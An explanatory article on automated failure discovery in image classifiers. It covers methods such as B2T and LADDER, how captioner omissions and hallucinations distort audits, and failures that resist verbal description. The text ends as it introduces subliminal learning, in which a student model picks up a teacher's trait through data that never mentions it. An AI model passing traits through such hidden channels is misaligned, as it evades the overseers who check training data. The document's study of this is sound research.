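# Blind Spots and Hallucinations of the Auditing Model in Automated Failure Discovery

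## How does an automated audit find failures, and where can it go wrong?

In an automated audit of a machine-learning model (the audited model), an auditor searches for inputs on which the model fails and describes in words what those inputs have in common. The auditor can be a single model but is more often a chain of models. When the audited model is an image classifier, the chain usually contains a captioner (a model that writes a text description of an image), a model that measures how well a text fits an image, and a large language model.

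Developers want such audits because a single accuracy figure does not show where the errors lie. A person might spot the pattern by looking through every misclassified image, but that is slow. Counting errors by attribute is rarely possible because, as *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) points out, most evaluation datasets have no labels for background, pose or lighting. An auditor supplies machine-generated descriptions instead, but its own errors end up in the list of failures that the developer reads.

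### Waterbirds on land

A slice is a subset of the data whose members share some property, such as photographs taken at night. An error slice is a slice on which the audited model does markedly worse than on the rest of the same class. "Markedly" needs a number in practice. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, require the error rate on the slice to exceed the error rate on the whole class by at least 10%. (Their comparison includes the slice itself in the class, which makes the test slightly stricter.)

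Many error slices come from a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lakes) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, "waterbird" and all other birds "landbird". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

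A classifier can do very well on such data by relying on the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, with standard methods and measured an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but accuracy was 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average stays high because it weights each combination by its share of the training data, and the combinations that cause trouble are rare there.

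Since the researchers introduced the correlation themselves, the resulting failure is a planted flaw, which is a failure deliberately built into a model so that an audit can be scored against a known answer. That makes Waterbirds convenient for testing auditors, but the test is easier than it looks. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds in the validation and test sets, so half the waterbirds in the auditor's validation set appear on land, where the model tends to fail. They warn that a typical validation set, drawn at random from the available data, would be as skewed as the training set. Only one waterbird in twenty would then appear on land.

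### From wrong images to keywords

Bias-to-Text, or B2T, is about the most direct way to describe misclassified images in words. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) present it in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. The method collects the images of a class that the classifier got wrong, captions them with ClipCap, and runs the captions through YAKE, a program that picks out keywords from the statistics of a text. The keywords for misclassified waterbirds include "bamboo", but also "bird", because nearly every caption mentions a bird. So B2T needs a further step to separate words that describe the failures from words that describe the whole class.

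This step relies on CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into vectors in the same space. Radford and colleagues trained them on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. A batch of N pairs has N² possible pairings, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairings (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) and lowers that of the others. The result is an image-text embedding, a vector space in which images and matching texts lie close together. The encoders only have to match captions to images, not reproduce the captions word for word. After training, anyone can enter a new word and get a score for how well it fits a given image, without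 labelled examples of what the word describes.

B2T uses that number in a subtraction. For a keyword a,

score(a) = (mean similarity of a to the wrong images) − (mean similarity of a to the correct images)

where both groups come from the same class. "Bird" fits the two groups about equally well, and its score is near 0. "Bamboo" fits the wrong waterbirds better than the correct ones, because more of the wrong ones are on land, and its score is positive. The score does not measure how often the classifier fails on pictures of bamboo, only how much better the word fits the failures than the successes.

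Anyone can check that the answer on Waterbirds is right, because bamboo forest is one of the two land backgrounds that Sagawa and colleagues used. In *Revisiting B2T*, El Kayouhi and colleagues reran the method using the public code and their own re-implementations. They confirmed that it can tell whether a word represents a bias, that it can extract such words from captions of mispredicted images, and that it outperforms other bias discovery methods. They could only partly validate the claim that the keywords improve CLIP's classifications, and they rejected the claim that B2T finds labelling errors.

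The method's final output is a word with a score, such as "bamboo". Kim and colleagues leave it to a human to turn this into a failure hypothesis, a statement in words that the audited model fails when some property is present or absent. The person has to decide whether the classifier fails on bamboo, on forests, on land, or on something else that tends to appear with bamboo.

### Handing the hypothesis to a language model

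LADDER, by Ghosh and colleagues, automates that judgment. It starts from the audited classifier's internal features, whereas B2T starts from captions of the images.

LADDER first learns a projection from the classifier's features into the image side of a shared image-text embedding (CLIP for ordinary photographs, specialised counterparts for X-rays and mammograms). For each class, it averages the projected features of the correctly classified images and subtracts the average for the misclassified ones. The result is a direction that should point towards whatever the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack. LADDER then retrieves the sentences that lie furthest in that direction, 200 for photographs and 100 for medical images. The sentences come from a captioning model for photographs, and from radiology reports and similar medical texts for scans. For landbirds, the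 top sentences describe birds perched on branches in a bamboo forest.

A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives these sentences but no images, and proposes hypotheses about which property the classifier depends on. For each hypothesis, it also writes test sentences that describe the property in various settings. LADDER averages the embeddings of those test sentences, computes how similar every image of the class is to the average, and treats the images below a threshold as lacking the property. If the error rate among those images is high enough, LADDER reports them as an error slice.

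LADDER looks for what the failures are missing, whereas B2T looks for what they contain. On Waterbirds the two searches are equivalent, because a waterbird that is not in front of water is in front of land. The choice could matter for other failures. For example, a smear on the lens is easy to name when it is present in the bad images, but rather awkward to describe as a missing feature.

Ghosh and colleagues give a medical example of why these audits are worth doing. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, usually treated by inserting a chest tube. In a public set of chest X-rays, the classifier they audited recognised about 98% of pneumothorax cases when a tube was visible and 31% when there was none. The tube is a spurious feature, and a serious one because the classifier does best on patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed.

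Another of their results is harder to interpret. Accuracy was 97.3% for waterbirds in flight and 68.6% for those not in flight. Sagawa and colleagues assigned the backgrounds by kind of bird, not by pose, so there is no obvious reason for flying birds to have had more water behind them. Birds with spread wings may be easier to recognise. But LADDER sorted the images by their similarity to sentences about flying waterbirds, and such sentences tend to mention the sea. If the similarity scores reflect the sea as well as the wings, part of the gap is due to the known effect of the background. Someone would have to label the images for flight by hand to find out. Ghosh and colleagues list among their limitations the method's reliance on captions and the biases that CLIP and the language model have from their training data.

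### Which comes first, the group or the description?

B2T and LADDER both use words to help form their final slices. Other methods form the slices first and look for words afterwards. Chen and colleagues sort the field by this difference into "tag-then-slice" and "slice-then-tag" methods.

Slice-then-tag methods cluster the failures by their position in an embedding space, and then a human or another model describes each cluster. Spotlight looks for regions of high error in the audited model's own feature space, while Domino and FACTS look for clusters in CLIP's. If the clustering is caption-free, meaning that it uses numerical features of the inputs or of the audited model, and no text, to form the groups, a group can form even when the auditor has no word for it. However, Chen and colleagues report that the clusters often lack coherence, because an embedding like CLIP's mixes many attributes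 and images may lie close for reasons unrelated to the task. The descriptions can also be nonsense, such as "a photo of setup by banana", an automatically assembled description that they cite.

Tag-then-slice methods first choose a list of attributes (such as weather, pose or object colour), then label the images with them and check accuracy for each label. AdaVision uses a language model to suggest scenarios and retrieves matching images, while HiBug tags a whole dataset with attributes listed by a language model. The resulting slices are coherent because all the images in a slice share a tag, but an attribute missing from the list cannot become a slice. Chen and colleagues criticize these lists for concentrating on the main object and neglecting the background, which on Waterbirds would mean missing the attribute that causes the errors.

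Tagging first is also difficult because attributes can be combined. With n attributes and up to m tags for each, the number of slices that combine k attributes is up to C(n, k) × mᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attributes out of n. Twenty attributes with five tags each give 100 slices of one attribute, 4,750 of two and 142,500 of three. Chen and colleagues treat this mainly as a problem of computing time, but it is also a statistical problem. If a validation set of a few thousand images is spread over 142,500 slices, most slices will be empty or nearly empty, and some of the nearly empty ones will have a very high error rate by chance.

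Auditors that cluster images first tend to fail at a different step from those that tag them first. An auditor that clusters first may group the right images but give the group the wrong name. Tagging first gives each slice a known name, but the auditor may never group the images that matter in a single slice.

### Missed failures and false hypotheses

An audit can fail to report a real error slice (a missed failure) or report a failure pattern that the audited model does not have (a false hypothesis). Every stage of the chain can cause a missed failure or contribute to a false hypothesis. The Waterbirds case is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

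An audit starts with the choice of data, before any model runs. If the validation set has only three waterbirds on land, that is too few for the audit to work, whichever captioner is used. And if the set has three misclassified waterbirds that all happen to be pictured with a boat, "boat" may look like a cause of the errors.

The captioner runs next, and it can leave out details. If it writes "a duck standing" and omits the forest, every later step that depends on the captions will miss the forest too. It can also hallucinate, which means describing a detail that is not in the input. If hallucinated surfboards appear in the captions of wrong images, they enter the keyword list just as real bamboo does.

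The step from descriptions to candidate hypotheses also loses information. A keyword extractor favours words that recur, so it may miss a background that the captioner calls "woods" in one caption and "trees", "jungle" or "greenery" in others, because no single word appears often enough. A language model can merge such words, which is an advantage of LADDER's design, but it can also merge too much, or propose a failure that its training makes plausible but the sentences barely support.

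The last stage tests each hypothesis against the images. The audit misses a failure if any stage drops the relevant property, because later stages cannot recover it. A false hypothesis has to pass the final test, so how many reach the reader depends largely on the quality of that test. B2T and LADDER run this test on an image-text embedding, and no person checks whether the property is there. If the embedding does not capture a property, a true hypothesis about it scores near zero and is dropped. If the embedding confuses the property with something that does cause errors, as it may have done with flight and sea, the wrong explanation passes.

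An audit's finding can also be true but too narrow. For example, an audit might correctly report that a classifier fails on waterbirds in front of bamboo, when the same classifier would presumably also fail on them in front of broadleaf forest. A developer who responded by collecting more pictures of waterbirds in bamboo would fix only half of the problem.

All of this assumes that the auditor's errors are independent of the audited model's. They may well be correlated, meaning that the two models err on the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent. A captioner that, like the classifier, has learned to expect small songbirds in forests could describe a misclassified gull among bamboo as a songbird on a branch. The caption would then agree with the classifier, and the classifier's mistake would look like a wrong label in the dataset.

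### How captioning errors change the measured gap

Part of this can be put into a formula. Take one property, such as a land background, and one group of images, such as the misclassified waterbirds. Let p be the share of the group that really has the property. When the property is present, the captioner mentions it with probability r. When it is absent, the captioner mentions it anyway with probability f. The share of captions that mention the property is then

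observed rate = rp + f(1 − p)

The first term comes from images that have the property and are captioned as having it, and the second from images that lack it but are captioned as having it. Rearranging gives an observed rate of f + (r − f)p.

An audit compares two groups, so write p_w for the true rate among the wrong images and p_c for the true rate among the correct ones. If r and f are the same in both groups, the f at the front cancels when one observed rate is subtracted from the other:

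observed gap = (r − f)(p_w − p_c)

The captioner multiplies the true gap by r − f, which shrinks it unless the captioner is perfect (r = 1 and f = 0).

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. Suppose a balanced validation set holds 100 waterbirds, and the classifier is right on 60% of those on land and 98% of those on water. It gets 21 images wrong, 20 of them on land, and 79 right, 30 of them on land. The true share of land backgrounds is therefore 95% among the wrong images and 38% among the right ones, a gap of 57 percentage points. If a captioner mentions a land background in 60% of the images that have one and 5% of those that do not, the observed shares are 57% and 26%. The gap has fallen to 31 points, which is still hard to overlook. If the captioner instead mentions the background in only 15% of the images that have one, and still in 5% of those that do not, the factor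 drops to 0.1 and the gap to about 6 points. Among 21 wrong images, that is little more than one caption, so the audit has almost no evidence of the failure even though the classifier is as bad as before.

More data can make up for some of this. The number of images needed to distinguish a gap from noise is roughly proportional to one over the square of the gap, so a factor of 0.55 requires about three times as many images as a perfect captioner would need, and a factor of 0.1 requires about a hundred times as many. When r equals f, the captions carry no information about the property, so more data doesn't help. When f exceeds r, the gap changes sign and the property seems to be associated with successes.

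If r and f are the same for both groups, a captioner can hide or reverse a real difference, but it cannot create one where the true rates agree. These rates may not be the same, because the images that a classifier gets wrong are often unusual, with the object half hidden or in a strange setting, and a captioner may well omit more and invent more on those images. Suppose that no image in either group has the property. Both true rates are then 0, so any gap that the audit finds comes entirely from the captioner and equals its rate of false mentions on the misclassified images minus its rate on the correctly classified ones.

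## What does the captioner leave out?

A captioner may well know ordinary terms such as "lake" and "chest tube", but an audit can still miss a failure that involves one of these objects if the captions seldom mention it. This corresponds to a low r in the formula above.

*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), a paper on detailed captioning, gives the example of a picture captioned "a cat sitting on a table near a lamp." The caption is correct, but it omits the cat's markings, the ceramic lamp base, a spiral-bound notebook and the grain of the wood. Checking the caption for mistakes would not reveal these omissions. If a classifier kept failing on cats next to notebooks, an auditor relying on this caption would not know that the picture contained a notebook.

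### Why captions are incomplete

Captioners learn from captions written by people, who don't list everything in a picture. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) explains these gaps with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation: people give as much information as the listener needs and no more, and they keep to what is relevant. Someone with a photo of a cat and a dog writes "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" would suggest that the position mattered. People also describe six cats as "a group of cats" and don't mention what is absent from the picture.

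Kamath and colleagues call this reporting bias, and they measured it in the training data of vision-language models. They searched the captions for keywords that signal each type of information, then read 100 matches per type in each dataset to see how many really described the image. In LAION-2B, a huge collection of images and texts from the web, they estimate that 0.1% of captions state a spatial relation, 1.7% give a count, 0.1% contain a negation and 0.2% place the scene before or after some event. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. In COCO, a research dataset captioned by hired annotators, more captions state a spatial relation (3.7%) or give a count (10.4%), but negation and time stay at about 0.1% each.

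Laina, Rupprecht and Navab (2019) point out in *Towards Unsupervised Image Captioning with Shared Multimodal Embeddings* that dataset builders often pay annotators per image, so the captions tend to be short and repetitive.

Captions rarely contain negation, which is a problem for B2T because it takes its keywords only from the captions of misclassified images. If a classifier fails on collapsed lungs without a chest tube, the captions would need to include "no chest tube" to reveal the failure, but a general captioner's training data contains hardly any such sentences. LADDER avoids this problem by looking for what the correctly classified images have.

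More data of the same sort may not help much. Kamath and colleagues argue that people's habits of description stay the same no matter how many captions one collects. Their scaling tests measure whether models can recognise positions, counts and so on, not what a captioner chooses to mention, but the argument seems to apply to both. Changing the instructions made more difference. On the same COCO images, the instructions for two newer datasets produced two to three times as many counts and spatial relations as COCO's own.

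A small experiment by Ghosh and colleagues shows how more detailed captions can help an audit. They pasted a yellow box and a red box onto bird photographs, and for one class they put the yellow box to the left of the red one in 95% of the training images. GPT-4o's captions described where the boxes were, and LADDER's hypotheses included their relative position. Captions that mentioned only "two coloured boxes" would have hidden the flaw.

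An auditor can recover some omitted details by asking for them. But someone has to know what to ask for, and a list of details to mention can have the same gaps as the attribute lists of tag-then-slice methods.

### Five captioners, one set of birds

*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* compares five captioners inside B2T, on Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the classifier has to recognise blond hair, and it does badly on blond men. The reporting bias described above applies fairly directly here, because CoCa was trained on LAION-2B and BLIP on COCO. The table shows which keywords B2T found with each captioner.

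| Class with errors | Keyword | ClipCap | BLIP | CoCa | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blond | man | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Waterbird | forest | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Waterbird | bamboo | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Waterbird | woods | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Waterbird | rainforest | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Landbird | beach | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
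| Landbird | ocean | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Landbird | boat | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Landbird | lake | yes | no | no | no | no |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the captioners agree on the severe biases but differ on the finer words, and that combining a few captioners would give a more varied list. That is a fair reading of the table, but Waterbirds is an easy test because the background fills much of each picture and can be described with many words. An audit that misses both "lake" and "ocean" still has "beach". A failure that involves one small object lacks such alternatives. The closest example in the table is "boat", which ClipCap, B2T's default captioner, missed.

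No single cell in the table is strong evidence. A "no" does not prove that the word never appeared in a caption, because B2T keeps at most 20 keywords per class and may have dropped the word at that stage. The paper's own results also vary without explanation. The full list of landbird keywords in its appendix has "ocean" first and "boat" fourth, although the comparison has ClipCap missing both. The matching list for waterbirds has no "bamboo". Presumably these lists come from a different run or a different captioner, but the paper doesn't say.

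### How a common property falls off the list

If the captioner often omits a property, the limit of 20 keywords can cause the property to be missed entirely. Suppose a classifier gets 50 images of a class wrong, and 60% of them (30 images) have some property, compared with 10% of the images it gets right. A person looking through the errors would probably notice the property. Now suppose the captioner mentions the property in one of every ten images that have it, and never mentions it when it is absent. On average, 3 of the 50 error captions will mention it, but there is a 4% chance that none will and a 41% chance that at most two will.

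Those few mentions then have to make the list of 20 keywords, where generic and repetitive terms take up many of the places. On the appendix's waterbird list, "species", "biological" and "biological species" fill three places, and "bird" and its variants ("large bird", "bird in flight") fill six more. Only four of the 20 words score above 1.0, the threshold Kim and colleagues use to select bias keywords. If the captioner varies its wording, even the three mentions may be split among different words.

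B2T's comparison with the images might well detect the difference between 60% and 10%, but the word never reaches that step.

Collecting more errors does not fix this by itself. With 500 errors, the property would appear in about 30 captions, but a word that had been in 5 captions would now be in about 50 and would still rank higher. (YAKE does more than count words, but Kim and colleagues got mostly the same keywords from simple counts, so ranking by counts is a reasonable approximation.) A better rule would compare the two groups before discarding any words. The property appears in 6% of error captions and 1% of the others, and that sixfold ratio would stand out. Under this rule the extra data would be useful, because many irrelevant words could reach the same ratio by luck with only three mentions, but few would with thirty.

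LADDER is less exposed to the problem because it does not need a word to be frequent among the error captions. Three captions could be enough to show the language model a property, although the model would still have to pick them out of the 200 sentences it receives.

### What accuracy after repair can show

LADDER also tries to repair the classifier by retraining its last layer, for each suspected property, on data balanced for that property. Ghosh and colleagues used the repaired classifiers to compare captioners by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the worst of four groups. The groups are combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds, and of hair colour and gender in CelebA. Before repair, this accuracy was 69.1% on Waterbirds.

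| Captioner | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLIP | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| ClipCap | 91.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 90.3% |

GPT-4o performs slightly better than the other three captioners on both datasets. Those three are within 0.4 points of one another on Waterbirds, which is less than the 0.8-point spread reported for BLIP over three runs. The paper also reports these results inconsistently. Its appendix gives GPT-4o 94.5% and 91.9% in what looks like the same experiment, and describes ClipCap as the weakest throughout, although the table shows ClipCap beating BLIP and BLIP-2 on Waterbirds. GPT-4o probably has a small advantage, but its exact size is unclear.

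Even a precise figure would be only indirect evidence of what each audit found. The repair needs hypotheses that separate land from water, and many different hypotheses would work. An audit that produced "boat" and "dock" might lead to much the same classifier as one that produced "ocean" and "lake". Missing a failure also doesn't lower the score if the failure lies outside the four groups that the benchmark measures.

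A useless finding may not reduce accuracy either. Kim and colleagues tested this with a similar repair on CelebA, adding the meaningless keyword "face" to the real one, "man". Worst-group accuracy went from 90.4% to 90.0%, which is within the noise. So two audits with quite different findings can lead to the same repaired accuracy. To find out what a captioner omits, one would have to list the important properties in advance and check how many appear in the audit's findings.

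### When the captioner lacks the vocabulary

Kim and colleagues also tried B2T's default captioner on chest X-rays and satellite images, rather than the everyday photographs discussed so far, and it failed on both. The X-ray captions were nonsense, such as "broken nose". The satellite captions, such as "city from the air", were true but no more useful than "bird" is for the waterbirds. They conclude that B2T needs a specially trained captioner in such domains.

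The gap also appears on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from countries at different income levels. There, the same method produced the keyword "hole" for misclassified toilets. One of the captions, for a picture from Cameroon, was "the hole in the ground". A human had to look at the pictures to supply the name "squat toilet".

For medical images, LADDER uses text that specialists wrote. Ghosh and colleagues found that real radiology reports led to better slices and repairs than reports generated by CheXagent and RaDialog, two models built for chest X-rays. For everyday photographs, descriptions from a general model (LLaVA) did about as well as LADDER's usual captions.

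The audited X-rays come from one public collection (NIH) and the real reports from another (MIMIC-CXR), so the reports do not describe these images. They supply sentences written by radiologists, including many about chest tubes.

Some of the deficit, however, may come from the instructions and the changed procedure rather than from any inability of the models to describe a tube. The instructions for the generated reports called for "relevant findings" and gave examples such as effusion and pneumonia, but did not mention tubes, even though a tube was the spurious feature that the audit needed to find. The generated reports were also used without LADDER's step of retrieving the most relevant sentences.

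*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines over 200 terms for camera movement, camera set-up and cinematography, which the team developed over a year with more than 100 filmmakers and other video professionals. The team also examined eight existing video-caption datasets. Untrained annotators confused a forward-moving camera with a zoom, where only the focal length changes. They described the bent lines of a fisheye lens as a "circular" scene. Even captions that tried to cover the camera work often left out shake, focus changes and tracking movements.

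Video-language models have the same weakness. According to Cen and colleagues, current models describe subjects and settings well but struggle with motion and camera work, and sometimes call the camera static when it is clearly moving. If an audited video classifier failed on shaky footage, these models' captions would describe the people and places but omit the shake. If most of the shaky footage was shot on streets, the audit might then wrongly attribute the failures to street scenes.

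This gap looks fixable. After training on expert corrections, an open model, Qwen3-VL, outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on their captioning benchmark. But the experts first had to decide which terms the captions should cover. In their workflow, people label things like camera shake before the model drafts a caption, because these are so easy to miss.

### How complete are captions now?

ClipCap dates from 2021, and current models write much fuller captions. Several recent benchmarks measure how much these captions still leave out. A language model receives the caption without the image and answers questions about the image, and the score is how often the caption contains the answer.

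The *OmniFysics-Captioner Technical Report* (2026) does this for videos of physical scenes, with about 8,000 questions and GPT-5.6 as the judge. Each question has four possible answers plus "Not Mentioned". With captions from GPT-4o, the judge chose "Not Mentioned" for 71.3% of questions and answered 26.2% correctly. The figures were 70.9% and 27.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 53.9% and 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The remaining 2% to 3.5% of answers were wrong, so on this test omission was at least 15 times as common as a misleading statement. The report presents a rival captioner, and its makers designed the test, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

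For still images, *CapProbe* (2026) found that the judge could answer 73.7% of questions from Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions, but 36.4% from those of GPT-4o, the captioner that did best in LADDER's comparison. These figures depend on the judge, and Gemini helped write the questions, which may favour its captions.

*CaptionQA* (2025) reports better results for the best models. It compares answers based on the caption with answers based on the image itself, and for GPT-5 the loss was between 5% and 14%, depending on the domain. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference from the other two benchmarks. A caption can be nearly complete for its testers' purposes and still omit most physical detail, and an auditor does not know beforehand which detail will matter.

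On the same benchmark, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, could evidently have reported much of what its captions left out if asked. It was only about 9% behind GPT-5 when both models answered questions with access to the image, but 32.3% behind when the judge had only their captions.

### Do longer captions solve the problem?

Longer captions cover more but also lead to more wrong answers. Among the commercial models in *CapProbe*, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the longest captions, at 561 tokens per image (a token is a word or part of one), and had the best coverage of all. Based on the published figures, the judge answered about 5% of all questions wrongly with Gemini's captions and about 2% with GPT-4o's. For an audit, doubling the rate of real mentions seems worth a few percentage points of error.

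But this kind of test catches a false statement only when a question asks about it. If a caption adds a surfboard that isn't there and nobody asks about surfboards, the score stays the same. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns against the same confusion with another benchmark, in which a judge checks whether a caption mentions a given object, such as a stain. Wordy models do well on that check because they mention more things, but the score doesn't measure how many of those things are real. The paper's remedy is to measure omissions and false claims separately.

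Longer captions also contain more padding. Despite their coverage, Gemini's captions rank near the bottom of CapProbe for information density, while GPT-5.5 scores almost twice as high on average density with captions of 222 tokens. In a method like B2T, longer captions supply many more candidate words for the same 20 keyword places. Unless the auditor also changes how it selects keywords, a property that the captioner now mentions may still be left out of the selection.

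## Which failures cannot be put into words?

A fuller caption can supply the notebook that a shorter one left out, because a captioner can see the notebook and knows the word. Some failures would stay out of any caption, however long, and this can happen in four ways:

- People can see what the failing inputs have in common but have no short name for it.
- The common feature is one that nobody perceives, such as a faint trace of the camera that took the picture.
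- The failing inputs resemble each other only in how the audited model treats them, so an accurate description would be a long list of unrelated conditions.
- The feature has an ordinary name, but the name appears only in a record that the auditor never received.

### Visible, but with no short name

Suppose a classifier fails on faces with a certain look that anyone would recognise after a few examples but that would take a paragraph to describe. An auditor that starts from words is unlikely to propose it. In *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, Li and Xu (2021) start from images instead, using a generative model that turns a list of numbers (a latent vector) into an image. Earlier research had found that shifting the vector steadily in one direction can change a single attribute of the image, such as a person's age, so a direction can represent an attribute that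 has no name.

Li and Xu search for the direction that most disturbs the audited classifier. They take a random latent vector, move it along the direction in steps, generate N images on the way, and measure how much the classifier's output jumps from one image to the next:

V = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ |P(i + 1) − P(i)|

Here P(i) is the probability that the classifier assigns to its target class for image i. The search adjusts the direction to make V large. For a gender classifier, a search without a penalty would find the direction that turns men into women, so a penalty pushes the direction towards a right angle with the target attribute and with any bias the user already knows about. The output is a row of images, and a person tries to name what changes along it. Even if they can't name it, the images show the developer what the classifier reacts to.

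The method can only find attributes that the generator can produce, and a single direction may well change several attributes at once. But a direction doesn't need a name until the end, when there are images to look at.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that missing words are a serious obstacle. If people and machines divide up the world differently, as they assume, some machine concepts have no human counterpart, and even those that look familiar probably differ in detail. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model that tracked sentiment fairly well on a standard test. The label can lead people to assume that the unit responds to sentiment as they understand it. An audit can mislead readers in the same way if it reports failures on "cluttered" images when the classifier is sensitive to something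 that only partly overlaps with clutter.

Some researchers propose coining new words. They add one new token to a language model's vocabulary and place it in ordinary prompts, such as a request for "a ___ answer". They then train only that token's embedding, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The word comes to mean whatever separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones. An auditor could perhaps train a word in the same way on inputs that a model gets right and wrong.

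So far there is little evidence that inventing a new word works for concepts that originate in the machine. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for what Gemma, a small open language model, counts as a good answer. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 on average, against 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" good. Gemma gives most answers a 4 out of 5, which limits how large the gap can be. Still, nobody learned from the new word what makes Gemma rate an answer highly.

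They also respond to the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. They argue that a model that surpasses people in some field will, if anything, have more concepts that people lack. Others might object that a complete map of a network's circuits would make names unnecessary, but biologists have fully mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without really understanding it, as they point out. They answer the demand for exact mechanisms with no abstraction by saying that nobody wants an explanation at the level of atoms.

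The most important objection for audits is that existing words are enough if one uses enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues more or less concede this, accepting that a long description may be possible for any concept. They reply that such a description would be cumbersome and hard to combine with other words, whereas "house" can form part of "houseboat" and "courthouse". That is a good reason to want a new word for daily use, but a developer who has to fix one failure doesn't need a reusable word and could manage with a paragraph.

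In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma on new words for seven concepts, then asked it to describe each word at length and to list synonyms. To compare these with the new words, they replaced the new word in the prompt with a description or synonym and measured how far Gemma's behaviour moved from its default (0%) towards that of the training examples (100%).

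| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words, while single existing words mostly did badly. These results support the objection, and they also count against methods like B2T that output keywords. But the experiment could hardly have shown that a concept can't be put into words, because each of the seven concepts began as an English instruction to another model.

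The row for "like" shows that an auditor can fail to find a simple description of a failure even when one exists. Gemma had learned the habit of saying "like" a lot almost perfectly, but its own description of the habit reproduced only a third of the effect.

Conversely, a word can have a meaning for models that no English speaker would guess. Gemma gave "lack" as one of the synonyms for its single-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. In an audit run entirely by models, a word like this could pass from one stage to the next, score well in the final test, and then mislead the human who reads it.

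People can sometimes learn a concept before they have a word for it. Hewitt and colleagues cite work by Schut and others, who extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. This is encouraging, but all four had won world championship titles, and a developer looking at puzzling X-rays may be less prepared to learn a concept this way.

### Features that nobody perceives

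Cameras and image-processing software leave traces in a picture that are often too faint for people to see. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether 47 image encoders detect these traces. They compressed each of a set of ImageNet photographs at one of six JPEG levels, chosen at random. Keeping the encoder's weights fixed, they then trained a linear classifier to predict the compression level from the photograph's embedding. They did the same for three levels of sharpening and three of resizing. For encoders trained on image-text pairs, such as CLIP, accuracy could exceed 80% on all three tasks, compared with 17% by chance for compression and 33% for the other two.

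To test for traces of the camera itself, the researchers collected photographs from Flickr along with the technical data stored in the files. The subject of a photograph could hint at the camera, for example if birdwatchers favor a particular model, so they masked the central 95% of every picture. They also put each photographer's work in only the training set or only the test set. Accuracy in identifying the manufacturer was above 20% with every image-text encoder and above 30% with some, compared with 11% by chance among nine manufacturers. These figures are low, but only a thin border of each picture was visible.

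Ramos and colleagues then checked whether the traces affect ordinary use. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder was given one photograph and had to find its partner among other pictures. All 47 encoders did worse when the other pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. The success rate could fall below 85%, even for an encoder that was almost always right when they came from the opposite type.

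Many auditors depend on CLIP. In CLIP's space, 70.0% of a Flickr photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54.1% for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. A method that clusters failures in CLIP's space could therefore produce a group that consists largely of pictures from old cameras. The group might be a real error slice, but the model that has to describe it cannot detect the cause and will describe something visible instead. Old cameras took pictures of old cars, so the report might attribute the failures to the cars.

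An encoder that is less sensitive to such traces would reduce the problem, but an auditor built on it would also be less able to group failures that really do depend on the camera. Ramos and colleagues found the weakest effects in encoders trained with heavy random distortion of the images, and confirmed the link by training a model with and without the distortion.

Most of these features do have names, such as "JPEG compression" or the make of a camera. Ramos and colleagues could find them because they knew the right label for every picture and could train a classifier on those labels. If a model relied on a trace that nobody had recorded, there would be no labels to train on.

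### A preference hidden in numbers

Text can also carry features that readers don't notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues demonstrated subliminal learning, in which a "student" model acquires a trait from a "teacher" model through data that never mentions the trait.

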